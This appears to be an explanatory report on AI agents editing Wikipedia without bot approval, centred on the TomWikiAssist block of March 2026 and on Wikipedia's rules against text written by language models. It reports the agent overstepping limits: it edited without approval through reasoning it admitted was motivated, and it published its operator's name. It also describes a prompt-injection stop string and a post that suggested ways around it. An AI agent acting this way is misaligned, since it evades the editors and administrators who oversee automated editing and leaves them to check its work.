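# AI agents that edit public wikis without permission: blocks, bot rules and responsibility

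## How wikis control automated editing

A wiki is a website that its visitors can edit. The best known is Wikipedia, an encyclopedia written by volunteers in hundreds of languages and hosted by the Wikimedia Foundation, a US nonprofit. Programs called bots have edited Wikipedia on a large scale since 2002. Its volunteers wrote rules for bots when software was much simpler. Each bot needs permission before it starts, its own account and a person responsible for it. In 2026, AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal, began to break these rules by opening accounts and editing without permission.

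### Open editing, accounts and blocks

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and changes appear immediately. This works because the software keeps every earlier version. Each page has a public history that lists every change with its time and the account that made it, and any editor can undo a change by restoring an earlier version (a "revert"). Each article also has a talk page for discussing its content, and each account has one for messages to its owner. Talk pages are wiki pages too, so every comment is an edit and stays in the page's history.

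People can edit under a registered name, usually a pseudonym, or without registering. English Wikipedia used to show everyone an unregistered editor's IP address, a clue to who made the edit. Since November 2025 it has given unregistered editors temporary accounts with generated names such as "~2025-01234-78", according to *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends* (Bri, Soni and Oltrepier, 2025), an article in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper. The name depends on a browser cookie that expires three months after the first edit, so one person gets different names on different browsers or devices, according to the editors' discussion *Requests for comment/Temporary account IP-viewer* (2025). Only administrators and a few other groups of users can still look up the address and list everything that temporary accounts have done from it, as Wikipedia's temporary accounts page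 explains.

Administrators are trusted users, nearly all volunteers, who can delete pages and block accounts. Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, put their number at only about 1,250 on English Wikipedia and 200 on the German edition.

A block stops an account or network address from editing but not from reading. Under Wikipedia's blocking policy as of April 2024, administrators block to prevent damage, not to punish. They can block someone from editing the whole site or only certain pages. A blocked user can normally still write on their own talk page, where appeals are made, but administrators can remove this access if the user abuses it. Four kinds of block are common, and they differ considerably in what they still allow.

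| Block | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Soft account block | Edits from that account | Opening a new account; other accounts at the same address |
| Hard account block | Edits from that account, and editing or opening accounts from the addresses it uses | An address with no link to the account |
| Soft address block | Unregistered edits and new accounts from that address | Existing accounts that edit from it |
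| Hard address block | All editing and all new accounts from that address | Accounts with a special exemption; any other address |

None of these measures stops a person from returning with a new account and a new IP address, because the software can't distinguish them from a new editor. The automatic address block that comes with a hard account block also lasts only a short time, according to SBN Wiki's *Blocking users*, a copy of the help text for MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia and many other wikis. Administrators could block addresses for longer, but addresses get reassigned and many people may share one, so long blocks also affect people who did nothing wrong. The remaining remedies mostly apply after someone has evaded a block. Administrators can restart the original block's duration and block the new account, and any editor may revert the evader's edits without giving a reason.

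Administrators usually give bots a soft block, because a hard block on a malfunctioning bot would also block its operator's personal account and any other bots running from the same address. The blocking policy reserves the automatic address block for disruptive or malicious accounts. It also treats a bot's edits as the edits of the person responsible for it, so if administrators block an operator for a week, they may block the operator's bots for the same week.

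### English Wikipedia's bot policy

Each language edition of Wikipedia can set its own rules for bots, and many have based theirs on English Wikipedia's. As of May 2024, the English policy covers programs that make edits automatically, with "no further need for human decision-making" once launched. A tool that proposes edits and leaves each decision to a person counts as assisted editing and normally needs no approval. The Bot Approvals Group, a committee of experienced users, some of them programmers, decides unclear cases.

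The policy treats bots more strictly than people because bots can edit far faster, each of their edits gets less scrutiny, and a faulty bot can do severe damage before anyone notices.

A prospective operator first opens a separate account for the bot. Its name should make clear that a program is editing, usually by ending in "Bot", and its user page must name the operator's own account. The operator then files a public request for approval, which must state precisely what the bot will do, how often and how fast it will run, and where the community agreed that it wanted the task done. Operators should be editors in good standing who already know the kind of work they want to automate. They must show that the bot is harmless and useful, and the group has turned people down for not defining the task precisely. In March 2024 the editor who closed *Bots/Requests for approval/Arjunaraocbot* (2024)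 denied the request as "too vague and open-ended" and told the applicant not to run the bot until a task had approval for trial.

If the request looks sound, a member of the group usually approves a short trial. The bot makes a limited number of real edits, other editors look at them and comment, and the operator checks every edit and fixes the mistakes. The group can extend the trial if problems appear, or skip it for a simple task from an operator it trusts. After approval, a bureaucrat (a user who can assign account rights) gives the account the bot label, which wikis call a "flag". The software then hides the bot's edits from the default list of recent changes, so that thousands of routine edits do not make other changes hard to find. Because fewer people will look at the bot's work once it has the flag, most of the checking has to happen before then.

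The approval process worked as intended for Addbot. Its operator, Adam Shoreland, worked for Wikimedia Deutschland, the German association that supports Wikipedia. In February 2013 he proposed a 32nd task for the bot, which was to remove from English articles the hidden links to the same article in other languages wherever the shared database Wikidata already held those links. Members of the group discussed the request and approved a full run within two days. Shoreland also got approval from other language editions and set up a public page to track the work. In March, as Geiger and Halfaker recount, Addbot undid 146,614 contributions by other bots in 20 days, with no major objections.

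Approval covers only the task in the request, though operators may fix faults and make small adjustments. A bot approved to remove deleted categories from articles, for example, needs new approval to remove deleted files. Without explicit approval, a bot should not exceed about twenty edits a minute. Unsupervised bots should also avoid changes that depend on context, including spelling corrections, because no programmer can foresee every false positive. Exceptions require either proof that no errors will arise or the community's agreement to let the bot run unsupervised, as with bots that revert vandalism at an error rate editors have accepted.

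An operator's duties last as long as the bot runs. Operators must answer questions and complaints promptly and politely on the wiki itself, where people can reach them without an outside account, and they should not reply from the bot's account. They must also repair any damage the bot causes. Many bots have a stop button on their user page, but adding one does not reduce the operator's duties. An operator who ignores complaints can lose the bot's approval. The group that approves bots can grant and withdraw permission for tasks, but it has no authority over the operators themselves. Complaints about their conduct go through Wikipedia's ordinary dispute procedures.

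Any administrator can block someone who runs a bot without approval, with no prior discussion. Operators need no approval only when they try a handful of edits on test pages or run a program on their own user pages.

Under the heading "bot-like editing", the policy says that fast or large-scale editing must stop if it goes against consensus or contains errors an attentive human would not make, though speed alone is not an offence. An editor who continues may be blocked. The rule applies whether the edits come from a program, a person with a script or a person working by hand, so administrators do not have to prove that software was used, which they often could not do from the outside.

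Small wikis manage with much simpler rules. The *Bot policy* of Halo Fanon, a wiki for fan fiction set in the world of the Halo video games, fits on one short page. Someone who wants to run a bot asks on a talk page, and if the community agrees, a staff member sets the bot label. A bot without permission is blocked "if caught editing". The bot must have no malicious intentions, follow the wiki's other rules and edit slowly enough at first for people to check its work. Preferably, it should also do a job no other bot is doing. The policy doesn't provide for a committee or appeals, or require operators to answer questions or repair anything. Smaller editions of Wikipedia can use a shared approval process, which Geiger and Halfaker describe as much stricter than the English one, but an independent wiki has to rely on its own policy and on someone noticing the bot.

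### From Rambot to ClueBot NG

*Bots vs. Wikipedians, Anons vs. Logged-Ins* (2014) dates the first large bot operation on Wikipedia to October 2002, when Derek Ramsey began using a program to add articles about towns in the United States, all from one text template. People had already been editing Wikipedia for more than a year, so The Stanford Daily's *Wikimedia explains combating AI in HAI seminar*, an account of a talk by Wikimedia staff, is mistaken in describing this program, Rambot, as the site's first editor.

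Sverker Johansson, a Swedish editor, built Lsjbot to write short articles about living species and places without using a language model. By January 2019 it had produced about 9.5 million articles, two thirds of them in Cebuano, a Philippine language that is his wife's mother tongue. Swedish Wikipedia accepted millions of the bot's articles before opinion there turned against mass creation and the bot stopped adding new ones.

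ClueBot NG, which appeared in 2010, is closer to today's systems. It reverts vandalism that it identifies with a neural network trained on past examples, so nobody specified in advance which edits it would undo. Its task can still be described in one line, and anyone looking at a revert can tell whether the bot did its job or made a mistake.

Researchers have disagreed about how well these older bots keep to their instructions. *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016) examined ten years of edits in 13 language editions, counted one bot undoing another's edit as conflict, and concluded that even bots designed to help come into conflict in ways their designers never intended. Geiger and Halfaker re-examined such cases, reading the related discussions as well as the edit records, and found that the great majority were routine maintenance. By the earlier measure, Addbot's clean-up would rank as the most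 aggressive bot conflict on record. Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, so the two were not fully independent, but they published their data and code, and the Addbot example is hard to dismiss. On this evidence, approved bots have mostly done what their operators said they would.

People who objected to a bot took their complaint to the person who ran it. R. Stuart Geiger describes one such dispute in *The Lives of Bots*, a chapter of Lovink and Tkacz's *Critical Point of View* (2011). In December 2006, an editor called Hagerman got approval for a bot that signed any unsigned talk-page comment with its writer's name. Approval took about 24 hours and a couple of technical questions. HagermanBot signed 790 comments on its first day. The guideline it enforced was old, and people had long added missing signatures by hand, but many editors were angry that a bot now did so instantly and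 without exception. One of them, Sensemaker, preferred to type a plain name and kept deleting the bot's additions. He wrote to Hagerman, who agreed within ten minutes to exempt him but changed his mind after another editor objected. Sensemaker then went to the Bot Approvals Group.

The solution was a list where editors could opt out of the bot. Rich Farmbrough, who proposed it, wrote that it was part of a "bots are better behaved than people" mentality, which he thought was necessary to keep editors from turning against bots altogether. He later created a marker that people could put on a page to keep all bots away, but it was not technically enforced and worked only on bots programmed to obey it. In the same month, another editor released a bot without asking for approval, and it left unsolicited reminders on people's talk pages. Administrators promptly banned the bot, and its operator withdrew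 it.

Geiger argues that bots are more than tools because they shape how the community works and force it to spell out norms it had left vague. That may well be right, but nobody in his account blames the program itself. The nearest exception was a joke in 2006, when the administrator Tawker let his vandalism-fighting bot stand for election to Wikipedia's highest dispute committee and had it protest that "Bots are editors too!" Tawker denied that he was speaking through the bot, but the editors who did not find this funny were annoyed with him.

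### AI agents and the people behind them

The operator of an AI agent writes a goal in ordinary language, such as improving a wiki's coverage of some subject. The agent software sends the goal to a language model, along with a description of the available tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model outputs the next step, and the software carries it out and returns the result to the model. This loop repeats until the model signals that the goal is met or something stops it. Many agents also keep notes between sessions. Lsjbot's program fixed in advance what its articles would look like, but nobody has written down which pages an agent will edit, what it will put there, or how it will respond if another editor complains.

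Such a system involves three roles. The operator starts the agent, gives it its task and usually supplies its accounts. The maker of the agent software writes the loop, decides which tools the model can use and often provides default instructions. The model developer trains the language model, which shapes its general habits, including what it refuses to do. *TomWikiAssist*, an article on The Wikipedian, a blog about Wikipedia, describes an agent from March 2026 with a different party in each role. A private individual had apparently set it up using the agent software OpenClaw and Anthropic's model Claude. A company that runs its own agents on its own model can fill all three roles.

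These distinctions hardly came up with the older bots. Hagerman both wrote and ran HagermanBot, as Tawker and Johansson did with theirs, so "the operator" was a good enough answer to who had caused an edit. Agents also write prose, and English Wikipedia has largely barred text generated by language models from its articles since March 2026, as Adair (2026) reported in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. That rule applies whether a person or a program saves the text, while bot policy covers the automation itself.

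Bot policy is based on four assumptions about an automated editor. The first is that it has one task, or a short list of them, which its operator can describe before it starts. The second is that it behaves predictably, so a supervised trial is a fair sample of its later edits. The third is that it edits fast enough, or in large enough numbers, for people to notice that it is a program. The fourth is that its operator is a known, experienced editor with an account on the wiki, who reads the complaints, can switch the program off and will repair what it broke.

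## TomWikiAssist: an individual's agent blocked on English Wikipedia

In early March 2026 an AI agent named Tom began editing English Wikipedia through an account called TomWikiAssist. Its operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial modelling software company Covexent. He had not given the agent a defined task or applied for approval, and the account did not name anyone responsible for it. Volunteers noticed the agent's writing within days, and an administrator blocked the account for running an unapproved bot.

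Much of the evidence is text that the agent produced. Between 7 and 13 March it published three posts about the affair on its blog, where it signed as "tom". The posts are useful evidence of what happened because readers can compare them with Wikipedia's public history. They are weaker evidence of why it happened, because a language model explaining its earlier output composes a plausible account from its notes and has no reliable record of what produced that output.

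### The articles and the first warning

The account wrote mostly about AI safety and long-term forecasting. Its new articles included Long Bets, about a website for public wagers on the distant future; Constitutional AI, about training a language model to follow a written set of principles; and Scalable Oversight, about supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Al Jazeera's Arabic-language report *روبوت يحرر الموسوعة.. صدمة ويكيبيديا تكشف مستقبل المعرفة* also lists an article on holonic manufacturing, a way of organising factories out of semi-independent units. The agent ran on Claude, a model made by Anthropic, which also developed Constitutional AI.

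Accounts differ on when the editing started. The Wikipedian and IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) both put the first edits in the first week of March, at most six days before volunteers flagged the account's work on 6 March. But the agent wrote in *What the CrabbyRathbun Post Missed* (tom, 2026) that it had been editing "for weeks", and Barrientos also reports in *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia* that it wrote articles for weeks. The March date is more likely, since The Wikipedian drew on Wikipedia's talk pages.

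The number of edits is also unclear. The agent described itself as editing "at scale", and Al Jazeera reported that editors became suspicious partly because it published so quickly. But The Wikipedian wrote that the account kept to a human editor's pace and volume. None of these sources gives a figure, though Wikipedia's public edit history would settle the matter.

On 6 March volunteers who check new articles recognised the account's prose as AI-generated. An editor called SecretSpectre used a standard first-level warning on the account's talk page to tell its owner that an edit looked like chatbot output and might contain invented citations. tom's *Being Flagged* (2026) dates the warning to 7 March, perhaps because of a time difference or because the volunteers marked an article before anyone wrote to the account.

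The agent replied that it was an AI. It also added a notice to its user page that an AI agent operated the account and took responsibility for the accuracy and sourcing of what it added. According to Al Jazeera, Jacobs later called this openness the most ethical course because concealment would have deceived the other editors. But the notice appeared only after the warning, and the agent wrote in *Being Flagged* that it should have disclosed this at the start. The notice also did not give editors a person who could answer complaints and repair damage, as bot policy requires.

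The Wikipedian reported that the agent ran on OpenClaw, but the agent signed two of its posts as running on NanoClaw, a later competitor.

### The block and the rule behind it

After the agent's reply, an editor posted a string of characters that is supposed to make Claude stop responding, and the account stopped posting. Lebleu, an administrator who edits as Chaotic Enby, then blocked it indefinitely. According to tom's *The Interrogation* (2026), published on 12 March, the reason was that the agent had not filed for approval and had edited at scale. The agent called the block "fair". A second round of argument on the talk page had also ended by the time the agent published that post, so Lebleu must have blocked the account between 6 and 12 March.

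English Wikipedia adopted its rule against text generated by language models on 20 March, more than a week after the block, but many reports wrongly tie the block to that rule. Most of the press coverage came at the end of that month. Barrientos wrote that editors had banned the agent "under new anti-bot rules", and Phonandroid's *Cette IA s'est-elle vraiment rebellée contre Wikipédia* also presents the ban as a consequence of the rule. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) mistakenly dates the rule to March 2025, before the block. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* (2026) gives the correct order. The confusion is understandable because Lebleu both blocked the account and proposed the new rule, as Adair reported. According to Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*, a consultancy's newsletter, the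 agent was not the reason editors adopted the rule.

The agent's articles broke an older guideline against using a language model to generate new articles from scratch, and editors could have removed them for that reason. But Lebleu blocked the account because it was run by an unapproved program, and could have blocked a program that only corrected dates on the same grounds. The block also did not depend on the rule against bot-like editing, which applies to fast or large-scale edits. Some editors argued that this rule already covered AI agents, while others replied that an agent can also do harm while editing slowly.

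### The questions and the conduct complaint

Less than a week after the block, Lebleu returned to the account's talk page to ask what its purpose had been, in case the agent was still active. The agent posted a long reply a day later that included its operator's full name. An editor promptly posted the stop string again, but this time it had no effect.

Lebleu also asked whether Jacobs had told the agent to edit Wikipedia or the agent had decided to do so itself. The agent replied that Jacobs had set a general direction and that it had chosen the articles. It added that Jacobs had not reviewed the edits before they went live and had learned of them the same way the editors did.

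In *The Interrogation*, the agent complained that the talk page discussion hardly touched on its edits and that Lebleu's question was "not a policy question". It had a point about the block, since Wikipedia treats a bot's edits as those of the person responsible, whether or not that person chose them. But the editors also asked who ran the account and whether there was a person behind it. Those were policy questions, because an operator has to answer both before a bot makes its first edit.

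The agent then started a section on its talk page, with "Conduct concerns" in the title, that amounted to a formal complaint against an editor. It objected under the civility policy that the editor had called it a "clanker", a slang insult for robots. It described the stop string as harassment because it interfered with a contributor's ability to take part in a discussion. It also argued that requests for the operator's identity were a personal attack on a private individual. The agent could not file the complaint at the noticeboard where administrators handle such cases because it was blocked, so it asked any uninvolved editor to consider doing so. An administrator then removed its access to the talk page as well.

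It is unclear how far policies on civility and harassment protect a program, and an editor can be rude to one without hurting anyone. The charge about Jacobs was different because the policies do protect him as a person, but he could have made it himself. Bot policy tells operators to answer complaints from their own account rather than the bot's, and in this dispute the agent answered. A blocked user keeps access to a talk page mainly to appeal. The agent had used its page to pursue a complaint about someone else, so removing its access was within the ordinary rules.

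The Wikipedian pointed out that *The Interrogation* omits the complaint. Someone who read only the blog would conclude that an administrator silenced the agent for answering questions.

### The stop string

The string triggers a safety feature in Claude. When an agent reads a wiki page containing the string, its software sends the page's text to the model, which should then stop responding. Anyone who can edit a talk page can post the string, without knowing who runs the agent or where, whereas only an administrator can block an account.

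On the talk page, the agent accurately described this as prompt injection, which means placing text where a language model will read it in order to change what the model does. Attackers use the same technique to make agents leak data or abandon their instructions, but the editors were using it in place of the stop button that many bot operators put on their bot's user page. This account had no such button and, at the time of the first attempt, no known operator who could switch the agent off.

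Sources disagree on whether the string ever worked. Gizmodo reported that it did not, and the agent wrote that it had no effect on its responses. According to The Wikipedian, it worked the first time and failed the second. The agent's silence alone would be weak evidence that the string worked, since the agent may have stopped for other reasons. But the editor named in the complaint later found evidence in the agent's public code on GitHub that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. If that reading is right, the string did stop the agent once, and the agent's statement that it had no effect was true only after the operator changed the code.

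Jacobs objected to the editors' use of bot-manipulation techniques. The agent described the string in a post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. According to Malwarebytes, the post suggested ways to get around it.

The first use is easier to defend than the second. On 6 or 7 March the account could still edit articles, and an ordinary editor had few other ways to stop it immediately. By the second attempt the account was blocked and the agent could write only on its own talk page. An administrator had just asked it a question there, and another editor was trying to stop it from answering.

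The string could only be a stopgap. It doesn't affect agents that run on another company's model, and an operator who learns of it can respond. If editors leave it on a page, it may also stop a Claude-based assistant that a reader is using to summarise that page. It has no effect on a person pretending to be an agent, which some editors suspected in this case. One editor answered that the distinction made no practical difference because Wikipedia would have to handle both the same way.

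### An agent that names its operator

Wikipedia strictly forbids "outing", or revealing another user's real identity. Pseudonymous editors rely on this rule, and some would face trouble at work or from a government if their names came out. Users may disclose their own names, so whether a disclosure breaks the rule depends on who posted the name and whether the person named agreed. Both are hard to determine when an agent names its operator.

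If a bot's edits count as its operator's edits, then Jacobs published his own name and nobody broke the rule. But nothing suggests that he decided to publish it, and according to the agent, he did not review what it posted. Wikipedia would therefore be treating him as having consented to something he may not have known about. If the agent instead counts as a separate user, then it broke the rule by revealing a private person's identity. Wikipedia could sanction only Jacobs for that, as the agent's operator, even though the rule was supposed to protect him.

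The name the agent gave could also have been false. Language models invent details, and someone who wanted to cause trouble for an acquaintance could tell an agent to name that person as its operator. Editors who believed it would then complain to the wrong person. Jacobs confirmed to the press weeks later that the name was correct, but editors could not have known this from the agent's statement alone.

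The Wikipedian reported that the agent gave the name unprompted. *The Interrogation* describes editors asking who the human behind the account was, but doesn't give the order of events. The two versions may describe different moments. Lebleu's question about instructions, as the agent quotes it, already refers to "Bryan", so he must have been named by then. An editor later asked the agent to identify Jacobs's GitHub and LinkedIn accounts. It declined, although anyone could search for them using his full name, which was on the page. The same editor emailed the account to ask whether Jacobs was reading, and got no answer.

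Bot policy requires operators to disclose only a Wikipedia account, which can be pseudonymous. If Jacobs had opened and declared one, editors could have questioned him directly and would have had little reason to look for him elsewhere. They could also have trusted his answers, because a message from the operator's account, unlike one from the bot, shows that someone accepts responsibility for the bot.

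### What the operator decided and what the agent decided

Jacobs decided to put an agent on Wikipedia. He told 404 Media, the technology news site that broke the story, that he had asked it to contribute to articles it found interesting (*An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*). According to Gizmodo, he said that "a bunch of important stuff" was missing from Wikipedia and that he thought the agent could do a decent job of adding it. In an interview that Al Jazeera summarised, he told Bill Adair that he was curious what an agent would do if it could choose for itself what was worth writing about.

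Jacobs and the agent agree that the agent chose the subjects and wrote the text, but their accounts of his supervision differ slightly. ForkLog's *AI Agent Protests Wikipedia Ban* (2026), which retells the 404 Media report, says Jacobs followed the first few articles, then let the agent carry on alone and stopped checking closely. That is more supervision than the agent described to Lebleu. Jacobs worried that the agent would make mistakes and found some of its articles rather strange.

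A model can follow an instruction to write about whatever is interesting without having interests. It selects subjects that its training and the agent's notes make likely, so AI safety is an unsurprising result for an agent built on Claude. One editor asked the agent whom "I" referred to in its messages. The agent later wrote that the question was hostile in tone but fair, and that it had no clean answer.

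Responsibility for the decision to skip bot approval is harder to assign. The agent wrote in its 13 March post that it had known a bot account needed approval before it could edit autonomously. It had used an ordinary user account instead, reasoning that the requirement did not apply to those. It called this reading plausible but also the one that let it keep editing, and it classed the episode as motivated reasoning. English Wikipedia's policy covers any program that edits without further human decisions, whatever kind of account it uses, so the reading was not very plausible. When the agent told Jacobs what it had done, he said he would not have stopped it. He believed that Wikipedia should judge accounts by the quality of their edits, and that it was fine if Wikipedia blocked the agent.

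The agent produced the argument for going ahead, but it was Jacobs's duty to get approval. He had given the agent a broad goal and left it to find out what the site's rules required. In the interview with Adair, he accepted full responsibility for any mistakes the agent made.

It is also unclear how much Jacobs shaped the blog posts. Much of the coverage presented them as an AI's spontaneous protest, although Jacobs had told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about what had happened. Phonandroid concluded that the decision to protest was his, and Gizmodo described the agent as performing personhood at its owner's behest. Both claims go beyond what he said. The agent had already blogged in February about another agent that published an attack on a volunteer who rejected its code. It had also posted about SecretSpectre's warning on 7 March, so it would probably have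 written about the block even without a suggestion. Jacobs may have proposed only the subject, or the argument as well. His messages to the agent would show which, but they are not public.

The posts are also milder than the headlines about them. Gizmodo quotes the agent's statement that there had been "no triggering event" before the block and presents it as a grievance. In context, the agent was criticizing itself. It contrasted its case with the February attack, in which the other agent was reacting to a rejection, and argued that its own error was harder to notice because nothing dramatic preceded it. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026), a philosophy paper on AI agents, opens with the case and describes the agent as arguing that Wikipedia's bot policy is misguided. *The Interrogation* makes the narrower claim that the policies assume a person and do not fit an agent well, though it does treat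 the editors as hostile.

### Accurate edits and prior approval

The agent's main defence was that its edits were sourced and accurate. It said in *Being Flagged* that it looked up research papers in the database of the preprint site that hosted them, checked journal articles' identifiers with the registry Crossref, and compared factual claims with the sources it cited. It admitted to errors, including wrong years, faulty citation formatting and poor judgements about which subjects deserved an article. When an editor pointed out citation errors in the Constitutional AI article, the agent fixed them the same day.

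There is some independent support for this. The Wikipedian called the Long Bets article a competent summary that could pass a casual review but not an expert one, and judged that the agent had caused far more drama on its talk page than damage to the encyclopedia. Editors accepted some of the agent's changes at first, according to IBTimes UK. They later replaced the Long Bets article with a redirect to another page.

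None of this is an edit-by-edit check. Finding a paper in a database proves that it exists, which rules out the invented citations SecretSpectre warned about, but it does not prove that the paper supports the sentence citing it. Readers have only the agent's word that it compared the two. The agent also conceded that SecretSpectre had been right to judge the text by its style without checking the citations, because reviewers have too many edits to examine.

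Jacobs called the ban an "overreaction". According to ForkLog, he objected much less to the block itself than to the attempts to manipulate the agent and find out who he was. He argued that editors would soon meet such agents routinely and needed more constructive ways to deal with them. He also thought agents could help by handling Wikipedia's difficult formatting and citation rules, which keep many people from contributing. In an interview with the journalism site Nieman Lab, reported by Beutler Ink, he described the editors as "quite disoriented and terrified". He told Adair that he partly regretted the effect on them, but not the experiment.

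Jacobs has a reasonable complaint about the methods. The second use of the string achieved nothing useful, and the search for his accounts went beyond what bot policy requires an operator to disclose. His argument that Wikipedia should judge edits on their quality is weaker, because he had stopped reading the agent's work closely and left that judgment to volunteers who had not agreed to do it. An agent can write an article in minutes, but checking each sentence against its source takes a careful reader much longer.

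Requiring approval in advance addresses this imbalance by limiting what a program may do until people have checked a sample of its work. Lebleu told Adair that editors worry about scale, because an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day" and cause far more disruption than a human editor, even one who uses a language model. TomWikiAssist did not do this, but an administrator who finds an unapproved agent cannot know how many articles it will write overnight, or whether the next fifty will be as harmless as the first few.

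The agent said it avoided the approval process because the process was slow. The real obstacle was probably the lack of a defined task. The Bot Approvals Group decided Addbot's request in two days, but it refuses requests that do not define a task. "Contribute to whatever you find interesting" does not define one, so the group would almost certainly have turned Jacobs down if he had applied.

According to ForkLog, Lebleu told 404 Media that editors had been very lucky to meet an agent that worked openly, since others have an incentive to hide what they are to avoid a ban. Even TomWikiAssist disclosed nothing until a volunteer recognised its prose, and its disclosure then helped establish that it was an unapproved bot. On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored their warnings and did not explain itself.

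## English Wikipedia's rules and detection tools for AI editing

An AI agent on English Wikipedia can break both the bot policy, under which an administrator blocked TomWikiAssist, and a separate guideline of 20 March 2026 that bars text generated by language models from articles. Editors enforce the guideline with several tools that detect careless AI-generated text fairly well. None of these tools can determine whether a person or a program is operating an account.

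### The guideline of March 2026

Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models forbids editors to use them "to generate or rewrite article content", because the resulting text often violates several of the site's core content policies, including the requirement that readers can check claims against published sources. The guideline makes two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, and may adopt some of them after review, provided the model adds no content. They may also use a model to translate articles from other language editions. According to Ta Nea's *«Με ανέκριναν!» Κραυγή διαμαρτυρίας από AI agent* (2026), translators must know the original language well enough to check the result.

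The guideline urges caution even with refinements, since a model can go beyond the request and change a sentence until the cited source no longer supports it. Some evidence for this comes from *Seeing Like an AI*, a study of how language models correct biased passages in Wikipedia articles, described in a research review in The Signpost (2026). The models removed 79% of the words that human editors had removed, but also made many changes the editors had not thought necessary. Paid online raters still tended to find the models' versions more neutral and more fluent, so an editor skimming a suggested revision could easily miss unnecessary changes. The study used models from 2022 and 2023, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

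The previous guideline, which editors promoted on 24 November 2025 (Willison, 2025), was much narrower. Its only rule was that language models "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch", so someone could add ten machine-written paragraphs to an existing article without breaking it. Many editors regarded the guideline as a placeholder, according to Adair.

Ilyas Lebleu, the administrator who had blocked TomWikiAssist, proposed the replacement with help from WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteers who have looked for AI-generated text since 2023. Earlier proposals had failed even though most contributors wanted a change, because some found the drafts too vague and others too rigid, as Lebleu explained in Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026). By early 2026 opinion had shifted, which Lebleu described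 as "cautious optimism turning to genuine worry" (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*). The workload had also grown. The Signpost (2025) reported in October that blocks related to language models were increasing, and 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes the complaint that editors "were being overwhelmed" by such cases. Lebleu told Adair that the new rule was a response to AI agents as well as to people who paste in chatbot text.

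Most reports, including Maiberg's for 404 Media, give the outcome as 40 to 2, while some give 44 to 2. Adair's figure of more than 40 participants fits either count. The exact number matters less than it would in an election because English Wikipedia makes such decisions through a request for comment, an open discussion that someone closes by judging whether the participants have reached consensus. Lodewijk, a Dutch editor who researches online decision-making, wrote in The Signpost that about 150 participants count as a meaningful turnout there. By that standard few people took part, although nearly all of them agreed.

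Many news reports call the rule a policy. Formally it is a guideline, which editors should generally follow but which allows for exceptions.

Editors also supported the guideline for different reasons. Hannah Clover, the 2024 Wikimedian of the Year, praised it to Adair for being simple and clear. David Lovett, who writes a newsletter about Wikipedia, did not think it was strict enough. Barkeep49, an editor who had written an early essay on the problems AI would cause Wikipedia, said it was important to Wikipedians that people write their content. The guideline's own justification is that machine-written text tends to break the content policies. Wikipedia's co-founder, Jimmy Wales, gave the same reason in June 2026 when he said that AI could not yet have a direct role in editing articles. He thought newer models made fewer things up but that the problem remained "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026,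 *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

The objection to errors weakens as models improve, and an agent with a good record could reasonably ask for an exception. But the objection that people should write the encyclopedia applies even when an agent's text is accurate. TomWikiAssist defended its edits as correct and sourced, which answers only the objection about errors.

### Machine-written text and unapproved accounts

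The guideline covers where an article's words come from and is separate from the bot policy, which covers whether a program may make edits without a person deciding on each one. Press reports often treated the two as one rule, as they did with the TomWikiAssist block.

Someone who pastes a chatbot's paragraph into an article breaks the guideline but does not need bot approval, because a person saved the edit. An approved bot that fills in a fixed text template with census figures breaks neither rule. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* describes how the editor Tilman Bayer used OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking to look for mistakes in each day's featured article. Over a month, it flagged 56 possible mistakes. The guideline does not stop Bayer from checking these and writing the corrections himself. An agent that found and corrected the same 56 mistakes on its own would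 need bot approval, even if each correction changed only a date.

An agent that works alone can't use the copy-editing exception, which covers an editor's own writing and requires a person to review the changes. Bot approval would not make the agent's prose acceptable, because it only gives permission to run the program. Agents are therefore limited to approved tasks that involve little or no writing.

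English Wikipedia also bars generative AI from talk page discussions, according to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, a 2025 review by Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains new editors. An agent that writes its own reply to a complaint there may therefore break the rule.

The March guideline does not mention agents or bots, and it left the bot policy unchanged. It is unclear whether editors have since amended that policy to address agents. Coverage of the guideline describes no such change, but small policy amendments rarely make the news. Lodewijk's experience on Dutch Wikipedia suggests that editors are more likely to add a separate rule than to rewrite the policy. He writes that editors there have added rules for new problems, but serious attempts to revise old policies have mostly failed.

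Other Wikimedia projects set their own rules on AI. German Wikipedia had already restricted its use in February 2026, according to Ta Nea. Wikimedia Commons, the shared collection of images and other media, accepts AI-generated files if they have a clear educational purpose and respect copyright law. The English guideline does not apply to Wikidata, and its reasoning would be hard to apply there because Wikidata contains structured facts and little prose. If an agent added facts to Wikidata, whether it had approval would matter much more than who wrote the text. Some smaller Wikipedia editions translate or adopt English Wikipedia's policies wholesale, so the March guideline may spread without much local debate.

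### The debate about protection against agents

English Wikipedia's editors had begun discussing AI agents before TomWikiAssist appeared. In mid-February 2026, someone opened a thread titled "AI agents are coming - what's the current state of protection?" on the Village Pump, the site's general discussion forum. By the time The Wikipedian described it in March, the thread had more than 140 comments from over 36 participants. One editor called AI "an existential threat to the project today" and another thought the destruction had already begun, while others were deliberately calm.

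Some English Wikipedia editors argued that the existing rule against bot-like editing covers AI agents, whatever technology they use. The bot policy also supports this view, because its definition of a bot is broad enough to include them.

The other side replied that an agent can do harm without editing quickly or in large amounts. It can copy a human editor's pace, as TomWikiAssist did. One participant was willing to bet that anyone in the thread could build an agent that edited Wikipedia undetected.

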